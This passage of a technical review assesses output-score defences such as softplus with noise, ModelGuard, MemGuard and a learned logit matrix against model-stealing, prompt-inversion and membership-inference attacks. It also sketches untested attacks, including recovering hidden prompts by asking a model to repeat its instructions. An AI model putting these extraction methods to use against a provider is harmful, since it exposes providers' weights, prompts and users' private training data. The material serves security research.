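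Subtracting 1 instead led to a different attack. Softplus outputs are always positive and are close to zero for low logits, so subtracting 1 turns many of them into numbers just above −1. The lowest score reveals the constant, which must have been subtracted from any score at or below zero. The attacker adds it back to those scores and inverts softplus.

A similar trick might improve the attack on positive constants. Softplus outputs are always positive, so adding 1 gives a score above 1, and any score below 1 must be unchanged. If most outputs are close to zero, most scores just above 1 have had 1 added. The attacker could subtract 1 from those scores and leave the lower ones as they are. Boyle and colleagues don't report trying this.

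Finally, they added normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a quarter of the softplus outputs. This version withstood every attack they tried. The noise has no single value to estimate and subtract, and it pushes some scores below zero, where softplus has no inverse.

The table compares these defences on Mistral-7B. KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the original ones, and is zero when they are identical. Top-50 agreement is the share of the 50 highest-ranked tokens that stay in the top 50.

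| Defence | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | KL divergence | Top-50 agreement | Result of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78 | 3.40 | 0 | 1.00 | Succeed |
| Add 1 to 25% of logits | 54.61 | 3.73 | 0.09 | 0.81 | Fail |
| Add 2 to 50% of logits | 49.28 | 4.49 | 0.38 | 0.66 | Fail |
| Normal noise on 25% of logits | 55.28 | 3.58 | 0.12 | 0.85 | Fail |
| Normal noise on 50% of logits | 53.65 | 3.74 | 0.22 | 0.76 | Fail |
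| Softplus alone | 57.78 | 3.26 | 3.22 | 1.00 | Succeed |
| Softplus, then add 1 to 25% | 56.67 | 3.35 | 3.25 | 0.92 | Succeed |
| Softplus, then subtract 1 from 25% | 56.87 | 3.39 | 3.26 | 0.93 | Succeed |
| Softplus, then normal noise on 25% | 56.55 | 3.37 | 3.27 | 0.94 | Fail |

Softplus with normal noise lowers the MMLU score by only 1.2 points and leaves perplexity about the same. It isn't strictly order-preserving, since on average about three of the top 50 tokens drop out. It also changes the probabilities far more than noise alone, with a KL divergence of 3.27 compared with 0.12.

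### What softplus does to the probabilities

The exponential of softplus(x) is exactly 1 + eˣ. Applying softplus before softmax therefore gives token i the probability

p_i = (1 + exp(αz_i)) / (V + exp(αz_1) + … + exp(αz_V))

before any noise. This is a mixture of two distributions. One is the model's own distribution, sharpened by α, and the other gives every token in the vocabulary an equal chance. If the exponentials of the scaled logits add up to 32,000, the same as the vocabulary size, the two have equal weight. A customer sampling at the usual temperature of 1 would then get a token picked uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary half the time.

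Boyle and colleagues didn't measure this effect separately, but they reported that on average 48 per cent of probability moved between tokens with softplus alone, and 50 per cent with normal noise. Some of this shift comes from α, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and the rest from spreading probability over the whole vocabulary. The average doesn't show how much each contributes.

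MMLU and perplexity scores would hardly change with either effect. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so its score depends on which answer the model rates highest. For the perplexity test, Boyle and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.1, where the model picks its top token almost every time. The results therefore show that the defence suits customers who want the model's most likely answer, but not how it affects customers who sample at higher temperatures. Customers who use the probabilities to judge the model's confidence would be misled.

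A provider could reduce the damage by adding a constant to all the scaled logits before applying softplus. In the example above, adding 5 would cut the uniform part from half the probability to less than 1 per cent. But it would move more logits onto the almost straight part of softplus, where the function disrupts the low-rank pattern less. Altering only the reported scores would leave the generated text unchanged, but the reported probabilities would still be wrong.

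Softplus may also contribute less to the high top-50 agreement than it seems to. For large positive logits, softplus hardly changes αz, so the gaps between the top tokens grow by a factor of α, or 2.5 on average. The noise stays the same size, so it is less likely to reorder those tokens. Multiplying the logits by α and adding the same noise, without softplus, would preserve the top of the ranking about as well. Boyle and colleagues don't report that comparison, so it isn't clear how much softplus contributes.

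### How strong the surviving defence is

Boyle and colleagues call for more research on attacks against softplus-then-perturb, including the version with normal noise. One obvious place to start is the three quarters of the scores that this version leaves free of noise.

An attacker could often tell which scores contain noise. Suppose a token's logit is low enough that its softplus output is below 0.01. Its score stays between 0 and 0.01 if no noise is added, but a noisy score lands in that range only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Among such tokens, only about one in 750 of the scores in that range would contain noise. The attacker could invert the scores in this range and treat most of the others as missing.

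The task would then be to fill in the gaps in a low-rank table, as in predicting missing film ratings. A table of 32,000 tokens by 10,000 prompts has 320 million entries, of which about 240 million would be free of noise. Specifying a table of that size with rank 4,096 takes about 155 million numbers, so the noise-free entries could contain enough information to reconstruct it, and more prompts would help. The random α only rescales each column.

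This attack is untested and could fail for several reasons. The attacker might not identify enough of the clean scores, especially among the higher ones. The gaps in the table would depend on the logits instead of being random, and filling in a table of such high rank is hard. Rounding the scores would also erase the differences between very small softplus outputs. Adding noise to every score would leave no clean ones, though it would probably make the model worse. With noise alone, raising the share of noised tokens from a quarter to half lowered the MMLU score by another 1.6 points.

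The evidence for the defence comes from one model and one group of researchers. Their GPT-2 experiments test only noise added directly to the logits, not softplus followed by noise. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a successful attack. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares ten other defences, but its attackers see only text and try to copy the model's behaviour, so the results provide little evidence about hiding h.

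### Disguising the width of GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues had already tried two simpler defences. In the first, they added normally distributed noise to the logits, using the same noise whenever a prompt was repeated. They measured the error in the recovered W at different noise levels for GPT-2 and for OpenAI's ada and babbage, but didn't report whether the noise hid h or how much it harmed the models' answers.

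Their other defence makes the model look wider than it is. They added 256 columns to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, each at right angles to the original ones, and added 256 random numbers to every hidden state. They made the new columns small enough to have little effect on the model's predictions but large enough to look real. The hidden dimension estimated from the singular values was then 1,024 instead of 768.

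Unlike a curved transform, this gives the attacker a plausible wrong answer, and requires no retraining. But it can only make h look larger, so the attacker still learns an upper limit on h.

The disguise also fails if the provider draws new random numbers for every query. An attacker can send the same prompt twice and subtract one answer from the other, which cancels the real part of the logits and leaves only the false part. With more than 256 such differences, the attacker can count the false directions and subtract that number from 1,024 to get the true dimension, 768. Because the false columns are at right angles to the real ones, the attacker can also remove them from the table and recover W as usual.

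The provider could prevent this by generating the random numbers from the prompt with a secret key, as Boyle and colleagues do with their noise. An attacker might then subtract the outputs of two nearly identical prompts, which would almost cancel the real logits but not the false parts. Carlini and colleagues tested the disguise only against the basic attack, so there are no experimental results for the repeated-prompt attack or the keyed version.

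## Experiments on copying a model's behaviour from altered outputs

To copy a model's behaviour, an attacker trains a second model, the student, on the first model's outputs. A transform changes the scores the student learns from, but the attacker can deal with this in several ways.

An attacker who knows the transform can invert it and train a student model on the original scores. An attacker who doesn't know it can fit it during training, by applying an adjustable increasing function to the student's scores and training the student and the function together until the result matches the reported scores. The attacker then discards the function. A small error in the fitted function could ruin a count of singular values, but it matters much less for copying behaviour, because applying an increasing function to the student's scores doesn't change its top answer.

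The attacker can also ignore the scores and train only on the model's top choice. An order-preserving transform never changes the top choice, so it can't make this attack less effective.

An attacker may be able to train a good copy even without trying to undo the transform. Applying softplus to Mistral-7B's outputs did not change its score on the MMLU exam, so a student model that copied the altered outputs perfectly would score as well on that exam as one that perfectly copied the originals.

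### Early defences

Most of the experiments used image classifiers, which return a probability for each class on a fixed list. Florian Tramèr and co-authors considered rounding these probabilities in 2016. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of (0.12, 0.31, 0.26, 0.31), which rounds to (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) at one decimal place, leaving three classes tied.

The reverse sigmoid, by Taesung Lee and co-authors, replaces each probability y with

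y − β[σ(γ log(y/(1 − y))) − ½]

and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here σ is the sigmoid function, and β and γ set the strength and shape of the change. The formula lowers probabilities above one half and raises those below it. It isn't monotone, because it can raise a very small probability past a larger one. With β = 0.21 and γ = 0.2, which Tang and colleagues used for a ten-class model, 0.001 becomes about 0.064 and 0.01 becomes about 0.055 before rescaling. The less likely class ends up ahead.

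Tribhuvanesh Orekondy and co-authors proposed prediction poisoning, which alters the output probabilities to disrupt the student's training. It chooses probabilities that maximise the angle between the resulting training update and the update that the true probabilities would cause. One version can change the top class and another keeps it fixed, but neither has to preserve the order of the other classes.

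### ModelGuard

Tang and colleagues tested these defences and two of their own on models trained to recognise between 10 and 256 classes. In the main attack, the attacker sent the target model 50,000 images from a different dataset and trained a student with the same architecture.

The first defence, ModelGuard-W, assumes that the attacker uses the altered scores without trying to recover the originals. It moves as much probability to the least likely classes as two limits allow. The top class must stay the same, and the absolute changes to the probabilities must add up to no more than a set amount. If that amount is 0.4, for example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), which reverses the order of the last two classes.

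Their second defence, ModelGuard-S, assumes that the attacker knows the defence and tries to undo it. It aims to leave as much uncertainty as possible about the original scores. Let Y be the table of original scores, Ŷ the altered table, Ỹ the attacker's reconstruction, and n the number of entries. Tang and colleagues prove that for any method of reconstruction,

E‖Ỹ − Y‖² ≥ (n / 2πe) × exp(2H(Y | Ŷ) / n)

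The left-hand side is the expected total squared error. The conditional entropy H(Y | Ŷ) measures how uncertain Y remains to someone who has seen Ŷ. If the provider applies a strictly increasing function to each score and reports exact numbers, no uncertainty remains and the bound falls to zero.

ModelGuard-S creates uncertainty by giving many different inputs the same answer. It keeps a list of stored score vectors for each top class and handles each query in three steps:

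1. It computes the true scores and finds the list for their top class.
2. If no stored vector is within the permitted distance of the true scores, it adds the true scores to the end of the list.
3. It returns the first vector on the list that is within the permitted distance.

Returning the nearest vector would be more accurate, but the answer to a repeated query could then change as the list grew, and the attacker could learn from the change that the true scores lie near a boundary. When Tang and colleagues tried this on the 256-class model, 2,335 of 50,000 repeated queries received a different answer. Averaging the old and new answers cut the typical reconstruction error on those queries from 0.300 to 0.193. Returning the first suitable vector avoids this leak, but a query that adds a new vector to the list receives its true scores.

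### Attacks that undo the changes

Tang and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks. In one, called D-DAE, the attacker trains small models, applies the defence to the models' outputs, and trains a network to recover the original scores from the altered ones.

Another attack, Partial Bayes, uses a lookup table. The attacker applies the defence to many possible score vectors and records the results. Given an altered vector, they average all the originals that would have produced it, which gives the guess with the lowest expected squared error. A complete table would be far too large, so Tang and colleagues sampled candidates only from the neighbourhood of each true score vector. A real attacker wouldn't know that neighbourhood, so these results are closer to a worst case than to a realistic forecast.

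The table gives the student's accuracy on two of the datasets, one with 256 object classes and one with 200 bird species. The target models scored 85.67 and 82.19 per cent, respectively. Prediction poisoning and both versions of ModelGuard had a permitted change of 1, which means they could move up to half of the probability between classes.

| Defence | What it preserves | Objects: scores at face value | Objects: strongest attack | Birds: scores at face value | Birds: strongest attack |
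|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 83.00 | 83.00 | 71.28 | 71.28 |
| Rounding to one decimal | Order, with ties | 79.53 | 81.76 | 63.27 | 66.33 |
| Reverse sigmoid | Top class | 76.92 | 82.81 | 57.71 | 71.35 |
| Prediction poisoning, top class fixed | Top class | 66.20 | 82.80 | 49.90 | 71.16 |
| ModelGuard-W | Top class | 56.02 | 80.83 | 32.14 | 67.69 |
| ModelGuard-S | Top class | 71.72 | 75.17 | 52.97 | 55.56 |
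| Top class only, no scores | Top class | 72.47 | 75.81 | 49.10 | 53.33 |

The reverse sigmoid and prediction poisoning gave almost no protection against the strongest attack. D-DAE, an attack that doesn't require knowing where the true scores lie, also worked well against prediction poisoning, raising the student's accuracy on objects from 66.20 to 80.16 per cent.

ModelGuard-W looks strong only against an attacker who uses the altered scores as given. Such an attacker reached 56.02 per cent on objects, while one who discarded the scores and trained on the top class alone, which requires no lookup table, reached 72.47 per cent.

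ModelGuard-S held up better because it returns the same answer for many different score vectors. It gave about as much protection as returning only the top class, while still giving customers rough scores. Tang and colleagues tested whether those scores could help identify images unlike the ones the model was trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the result stayed at 0.8 or above when the permitted change was at most 0.75, compared with 0.5 when only the top class is returned.

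None of these defences applies a strictly increasing function, so the experiment doesn't test one directly. Rounding comes closest, and it lowered the accuracy of the attacker's copy by 1.2 points on objects and 5.0 on birds. The results for returning only the top class suggest a limit on what an order-preserving transform could achieve. Hiding every score in this way lowered accuracy by about 7 points on objects and 18 on birds, but by less than 2 on a ten-class dataset. Tang and colleagues conclude that no defence that preserves the top class can give much protection to a model with so few classes.

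This is partly because an attacker can rebuild rough scores from top classes. In the smoothing attack, the attacker sends several slightly shifted or rotated copies of each image and averages the answers. If the model labels seven of ten copies as one species and three as another, the student model learns that the two look alike. When the attacked model returned only the top class, smoothing raised the student's accuracy on images of objects from 72.47 to 75.81 per cent.

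Scores matter more to an attacker with little data. When the attacker had only 1,000 real images and generated the rest, hiding the scores cut the student's best accuracy on objects from about 63 to 32 per cent. ModelGuard-S cut it only to about 43 per cent, so its rough scores did help the attacker here.

### A learned transform for language models

*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* applies a similar idea to language models. The provider multiplies the logits by a learned matrix before softmax:

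z′ = (I + AB)z

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves the logits unchanged, and AB is a correction. A is V × 32 and B is 32 × V. Each new logit can depend on all the old ones, so the transform doesn't have to preserve their order.

The stated aim is to reduce the information the logits carry about the input beyond what the correct next token reveals. Nobody can compute that quantity directly for a large language model, so the training minimises a substitute with two parts:

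loss = L_CE + λ cos(g, g′)

L_CE is the usual prediction error, which keeps the model accurate. The vectors g and g′ are the training updates that a stand-in student would receive from the original and altered logits. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and λ sets the cosine's weight. In training, the cosine fell from 1 to about −0.2, which corresponds to an angle of about 102 degrees between the two updates.

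The defence lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B only slightly on two of the three tests. Accuracy fell from 80.89 to 79.83 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 73.85 to 72.84 per cent on MMLU. It fell further on MATH-500, a harder set of problems, from 53.8 to 50.4 per cent. These tests use the model's top choice at each step, so they don't measure the effect on customers who sample or who need accurate probabilities.

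The next table gives students' accuracy on GSM8K with the standard distillation method. All the students learned from the dataset's worked solutions, and those in the last two columns also learned from the larger model's scores.

| Student | Solutions only | With original scores | With altered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.39 | 73.09 | 71.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.83 | 62.85 | 58.53 |
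| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.54 | 38.06 | 35.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.85 | 46.25 | 42.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.40 | 23.96 | 20.09 |

The largest drop on GSM8K for these students was 12 points, for the 1.5-billion-parameter student trained with another distillation method. Some students trained on altered scores also kept repeating their final answer instead of stopping.

An attacker who noticed the damage could stop using the scores. The 1.5-billion-parameter student in the table would then reach 58.83 per cent instead of 62.85, a loss of 4 points. The 3-billion-parameter student still did better with the altered scores than with none. Even the original scores didn't help the two Llama students.

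On MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the explanations that the Qwen students trained on, so a student trained without scores was already copying the larger model's text. Adding the original scores with the standard method improved the three students' accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.7 points.

The reported falls may also be somewhat too large, because the researchers tried several training settings and say they chose results where the defence was more effective. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, and some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

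They didn't test a student that knew the matrix or tried to undo it. Undoing it looks easy for an attacker who has A and B, because the inverse is

(I + AB)⁻¹ = I − A(I + BA)⁻¹B

Undoing the learned matrix requires inverting only the 32-by-32 matrix I + BA, which is almost always possible. Softmax still hides one constant per prompt, as it does with other transforms applied before it. The paper proves that the learned matrix can't increase the information in the logits, but an invertible matrix doesn't reduce it either. The learned matrix therefore probably misleads student models without removing what they could learn.

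A student that copied the altered scores perfectly would score 79.83 per cent on GSM8K, the same as the defended model. The protection therefore depends on students failing to fit the altered scores well, and a larger student or a different training method might fit them better. The matrix also wouldn't hide h, because multiplying every logit vector by the same matrix can't raise the rank of the logit matrix.

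### Low rank across whole sequences

Training a student is practical but not guaranteed to succeed. Theorists have looked for methods that provably copy a language model, and some of these rely on a broader version of the low-rank pattern in the logits.

The ordinary logit matrix covers only the next token. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built a larger table that covers whole continuations. Each row is a history, such as a prompt. Each column pairs a future (text that might follow the history) with one possible next token. Each entry is the centred logprob of that token after the history and the future.

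Low-rank tables closely approximated such tables for several open models, using up to about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. The singular values decline gradually, without a sharp drop like the one at h. For OLMo-7B, the i-th singular value is roughly proportional to i^(−0.536). When the exponent's magnitude is above one half, a fixed rank can achieve a given relative accuracy however large the table grows. This pattern doesn't follow from the ordinary low rank of the logits. It was missing from a model before training and appeared early on.

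Golowich and colleagues used the pattern to generate text indirectly. They expressed one prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows for unrelated prompts, some of them random strings of tokens. To continue the original prompt, they appended the text generated so far to each unrelated prompt, collected the next-token logits, combined them with the same weights, and sampled a token. The results were closer to the model's own predictions than an earlier training checkpoint's predictions were. They had to query the original prompt to find the weights, but they suggest a different model might supply them.

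A nonlinear transform of the scores would disrupt this method unless the attacker could invert it, because a weighted-sum relation that holds for logits generally fails for nonlinear functions of them.

### What each theorem requires

Three theorems guarantee that an attacker can learn a close copy of a model. In each, the number of queries and the computing time are polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and the accuracy required. The theorems differ in what the attacker can ask for and in their assumptions about the model.

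*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends its first theorem to models whose logits have only approximately low rank. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) requires no scores but assumes that the probabilities, rather than the logits, have low rank.

| Theorem | What the attacker requests | What must have low rank |
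|---|---|---|
| Golowich and colleagues, first theorem | Next-token logits after any chosen text | Logits across sequences, exactly |
| Golowich and colleagues, second theorem | Next-token logits after any chosen text | Logits across sequences, approximately |
| Liu and Moitra | A random continuation of any chosen text | Probabilities of whole continuations |

The first two theorems use logits because learning from random text samples can be too hard, even for models of rank 2. Such a model can produce a string of random bits followed by one more bit, which indicates whether a secret set of positions contains an odd or even number of ones but is sometimes wrong. Finding the secret positions from random examples is a well-known problem that researchers believe has no efficient solution.

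An API customer can choose which inputs to submit instead of relying on random examples. They can submit a string twice, changing one bit the second time, and see whether the last bit tends to change too. Repeating this a few times for each position reveals the secret set. The hardness result therefore doesn't show that hiding scores makes a provider safe.

Even with chosen prompts, text reveals very little about unlikely tokens. Golowich and colleagues give the example of two models with two-token vocabularies, one with logits of 40 and 0 and the other with logits of 40 and 20. Both produce the first token almost every time, so samples don't distinguish them, though logprobs would. The difference matters if a method divides the logits by 40, as it might when combining rows, because the first token's probability then becomes 0.73 in the first model and 0.62 in the second.

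The second theorem allows for small errors in the logits, so light rounding or weak noise wouldn't necessarily invalidate it. But it assumes the approximation error falls much faster with rank than it does in practice. On OLMo2-1B, Golowich and colleagues found the error to be roughly proportional to d^(−0.1), where d is the rank. At that rate, cutting the error to a tenth would take a rank ten billion times as large. They also ran a simplified version of their method on a very small story-writing model, using a rank of 4,000. The copy wrote readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

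Liu and Moitra make a stronger assumption about the model. Their assumption covers hidden Markov models, an older kind of language model that moves between a limited number of internal states, but Golowich and colleagues consider such models too simple to generate meaningful language. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an attacker can copy a modern model from its text, but it does give an example of a complete attack that uses no scores.

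### Attacks that use only text

If a provider transforms only the reported scores, an attacker who trains on the text is unaffected, whether the transform is public or secret, fixed or different for every prompt. The same is true if the provider adds noise to the scores or rounds them.

The attacker can even use sampled text to estimate the probabilities that the transform was meant to hide. In the toy model, token A has a probability of 0.24 on the first prompt. An attacker who samples the next token 10,000 times and counts how often A appears will usually estimate this probability to within 0.01. This works only for fairly common tokens, since a token with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly not appear in the samples.

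If the provider applies an order-preserving transform before sampling, the text changes unless the API always picks the top token. An attacker who trains on the changed text copies the transformed model, which is the model customers pay to use. A transform that made this copy much less useful would usually make the service less useful too.

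## Experiments on reconstructing prompts and training data

Besides a model's weights and behaviour, a company may want to hide the instructions it places before a customer's text, or the medical records it trained a classifier on. Attackers can recover some of this information from the model's scores, and often from its top choice alone.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

Next-token probabilities depend on the whole preceding text, so they contain information about it. To test how long this information persists, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym. Far from the replaced word, many bits of the 16-bit probabilities still differed from the originals. Much of this information was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

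They then trained a second model, the inverter, to work backwards from the probabilities to the prompt:

1. They collected 2.33 million prompts, ran Llama 2 7B on them, and recorded the probabilities of all 32,000 possible next tokens.
2. They took logarithms, cut each list into 42 pieces of up to 768 numbers, and converted each piece into a form that T5, a small open language model, could read as if it were a word.
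3. They trained T5 to write out the prompt.

The inverter exactly recovered 26.6 per cent of the prompts it hadn't seen for the base model and 23.4 per cent for the chat version. Many of its other reconstructions were close. For example, it reconstructed a question about the "Charles 'Chick' Evans Memorial Scholarship" as one about the "Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program". An inverter trained on the chat model's text instead of its probabilities recovered no prompts exactly, though it got many of the words right.

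*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by using the low rank of the logits. The method subtracts a reference token's logprob from the others, which cancels the constant that softmax introduces. Each difference is a weighted sum of the h numbers in the hidden state, so h differences are generally enough to determine the rest.

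In the toy model, with D as the reference on prompt 1, the differences are 1 for A and −1 for B. Those two numbers determine the hidden state, (3, 1), and therefore C's difference of 2. An attacker who doesn't know W can give the two differences to the inverter directly.

This reduces the number of logprobs an attacker would need for each generated token, from 100,277 to about 4,600 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nazir and colleagues could therefore give the inverter the logprobs from many tokens of the model's reply, not just the first. The table gives the percentage of prompts recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat. The text-only method is by Collin Zhang and co-authors.

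| What the inverter uses | General instructions | Coding prompts | Helpful/harmless dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| All scores, one token (Morris and colleagues) | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Compressed scores, one token | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Compressed scores, 16 tokens | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| Compressed scores, 64 tokens | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

Longer replies help partly because models tend to repeat or paraphrase the prompt. In one example, the inverter recovered the word "afraid" after the model wrote "fear".

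The companies' standing instructions, or system messages, were much harder to recover. The best inverter's BLEU score, which measures overlap with the true text from 0 to 100, was 79.4 on general instructions but only 7.7 and 10.8 on two collections of system messages. Nazir and colleagues suggest that chat training makes models less likely to reveal these messages. The inverter also recovered fewer prompts from the newer Llama 3.1 8B, reaching at most 32.6 per cent of general instructions.

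### Temperature, truncation and curved transforms

Morris and colleagues tested temperature as a defence. Their inverter got worse as the temperature moved away from 1 in either direction. However, they appear to have trained the inverter only on unaltered probabilities. An attacker who knew the temperature could rescale the scores before inverting them, so the drop in performance probably reflects the inverter's limits more than the defence's strength.

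They also tried truncation, which removes some of the probabilities. Their inverter recovered prompts poorly unless it had almost the whole list. But Nazir and colleagues trained an inverter on the probabilities of only about 4,200 randomly chosen tokens, and it matched the full list's results on general instructions. An API that shows only the top five or twenty scores still removes a lot of information, unless the attacker can recover the missing scores through logit bias.

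No one appears to have published a test of a curved transform against prompt inversion. Such a transform would prevent the use of the linear shortcut, but the scores for slightly more than h tokens would still generally determine the hidden state, and an inverter can learn a nonlinear relationship. The inverter that Nazir and colleagues trained already begins with a nonlinear layer.

Keeping the function secret wouldn't help much if it stayed the same. An attacker can send their own prompts to the API, collect the transformed scores, and train an inverter on those pairs without working out the function. A function that changes with each prompt would be harder to learn from, but the attacker could instead train on the order of the tokens by score, which was enough to reveal the hidden dimension in Boyle and colleagues' experiment. Nobody seems to have tried using this order to reconstruct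 prompts.

Going by the attacks in the table, recovery of general instructions would fall from 51.1 to 21.1 per cent if the provider hid everything but the text. An order-preserving transform that changes only the reported scores can't protect prompts better than that, because it leaves the text visible. In some text-only attacks, the attacker needs no inverter and just asks the model to repeat its instructions. On the base version of Llama 2, which has no chat training, the best of 20 such requests recovered 61.5 per cent of the coding prompts exactly, more than any inverter did. Morris and colleagues chose the best request after seeing the results, so a real attacker might do worse. None of the requests recovered a prompt exactly from the chat model.

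### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in a model's training data, which can reveal private facts. For example, if a company trained a model only on cancer patients' records, anyone who learns that a person's record was included also learns that the person had cancer.

Most of these attacks rely on overfitting, where a model does better on its training examples than on new ones. A simple attack predicts that a record was in the training data if the model's confidence in its top answer is above a threshold τ.

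Applying a fixed, strictly increasing function f to each score doesn't stop this attack, because a score p is above the threshold τ exactly when f(p) is above f(τ). An attacker who doesn't know f can choose a new threshold using records known to be outside the training data. The defence is more likely to work if the function changes from query to query, because the attacker then can't compare scores between records.

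Rounding did little to stop these attacks either. In *MemGuard*, Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019) trained an attack on scores rounded to one decimal place. Its accuracy at inferring membership on three datasets was 72.9, 69.2 and 63.0 per cent, compared with 73.0, 68.9 and 62.9 per cent for the same attack on unrounded scores. Random guessing would be right half the time.

### MemGuard

MemGuard, the defence that Jia and colleagues proposed, adds noise designed to confuse the attacker's classifier. The provider trains its own membership classifier and handles each query as follows:

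1. It looks for the smallest change to the scores that makes its classifier give even odds on membership. The top label must stay the same, and the scores must still be valid probabilities.
2. It applies this change with a probability chosen to keep the average distortion within a set budget.
3. It makes the random choice from a hash of the query, so a repeated query always gets the same answer.

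MemGuard can change the order of the lower classes, so it can alter outputs in more ways than an order-preserving transform can. Jia and colleagues tested it on a dataset of places that people visited. The strongest attack was right 81.1 per cent of the time without the defence, but with it, every attack they tried was no more accurate than random guessing.

None of those attacks was a good test of what the top label reveals. An attacker who knows a record's true label can guess that the record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. If half the records tested are from the training data, the accuracy of this attack is

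½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

The location classifier correctly labelled 100 per cent of its training data and 60.32 per cent of other data, so this attack would be right about 70 per cent of the time. MemGuard can't affect that figure, because it never changes the top label. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) also found that the original tests of MemGuard hadn't included attackers who adapt to the defence.

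### Attacks that use only the label

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) shows how an attacker who sees only a model's labels can infer whether an example was in its training data. Models are usually more confident about training examples, so those examples must be changed more before the model gives them a different label. The attacker measures the size of that change and uses it in place of the missing confidence score.

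In a linear classifier with two classes, a record's distance from the boundary between the classes gives exactly the same information as its confidence score. With weights w and bias b, the confidence for a record x is σ(w·x + b), where σ is the sigmoid function, and the distance is (w·x + b)/‖w‖. Both increase with w·x + b, so they rank records in the same order. For deep networks the relationship is only approximate.

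Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured this in three ways. They searched for the nearest input with a different label, added random noise and counted how often the label changed, and shifted or rotated images slightly. The table compares the accuracy of the random-noise attack, which used 10,000 queries per record, with that of attacks that used the scores.

| Data | Correct or incorrect label only | Scores, no defence | Scores, MemGuard | Random noise and labels, with or without MemGuard |
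|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 73.9 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| Purchases | 67.1 | 86.1 | 50.0 | 87.4 |
| Locations | 72.1 | 92.6 | 50.0 | 89.2 |
| Census records | 58.7 | 59.9 | 50.0 | 58.7 |

MemGuard reduced the score attack to guessing but had no effect on the label attack.

Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, reached similar results with two attacks, one of which measures an image's distance from the model's decision boundary. For their most overfitted model of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the change needed to alter the predicted label averaged 1.08 for training images and 0.11 for others.

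In their other attack, which doesn't alter the record, the attacker labels a separate set of images with the target model, trains a copy on those labels, and runs an ordinary score attack on the copy. The copy is more confident about the target's training images than about others, even though it was not trained on them. The provider's transform doesn't affect this attack because the attacker reads the scores from the copy.

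### Reconstructing training inputs

Model inversion tries to recreate the inputs a model was trained on. It usually produces a typical example of a class rather than an exact record. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) points out that many different inputs share a label such as "dog", so the label can't identify one of them. In face recognition, however, each class is one person, so a typical example of the class shows that person's face.

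In 2015, Matt Fredrikson and co-authors published an attack of this kind that used confidence scores, and they considered rounding the scores as a simple countermeasure. Rounding hides the small changes in confidence that an attacker uses to judge whether an image is getting closer to the target, but it gives no protection against an attacker who uses only labels.

Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, developed an attack that uses only labels. It starts with an image generator trained on public photographs of other people:

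1. The attacker generates faces at random until the target model labels one as the person they want.
2. They make many variations of that face, all the same distance from it in the generator's internal coordinates, and ask the model to label them.
3. They move away from the variations that got a different label.
4. When every variation gets the right label, they increase the distance and repeat the process.

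The reconstructed face ends up deep inside the region that the model assigns to that person, where it is likely to be most typical of them. Kahla and colleagues report that this label-only attack worked better than an earlier attack using scores, and about as well as one with full access to the model. Labels can't contain more information than the scores they come from, so this shows that the earlier attack used the scores inefficiently.

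Later work improved on this. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) train substitute models on the target's labels, then attack the substitutes, to which they have full access. They report a gain of more than 15 per cent over the previous best label-only attack on every benchmark. In *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022) use the target's error rate to estimate distances to the decision boundary, then use these distances to generate replacements for the hidden scores.

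An attacker who has most of a record can use a model's predicted labels to fill in a missing attribute. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) describes an attack that tries each possible value, such as married or single, and checks which ones lead the model to predict the record's known outcome. If only one value does, it is probably the true one. The paper notes that rounding the model's scores or adding noise to them has no effect on this attack.

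### The minimum leakage

As with copying a model's behaviour, an order-preserving transform can't weaken attacks that use only the top label. Whatever they can learn from the original model, they can also learn from the protected one. In terms of mutual information, for any secret S,

I(S; top label) ≤ I(S; order of all labels) ≤ I(S; reported scores)

The first inequality holds because the order includes the top label, and the second because the scores determine the order if there are no ties. Every order-preserving transform therefore leaks at least as much as the top label does. Choquette-Choo and colleagues make the same point about any defence that hides information in the scores while keeping the label.

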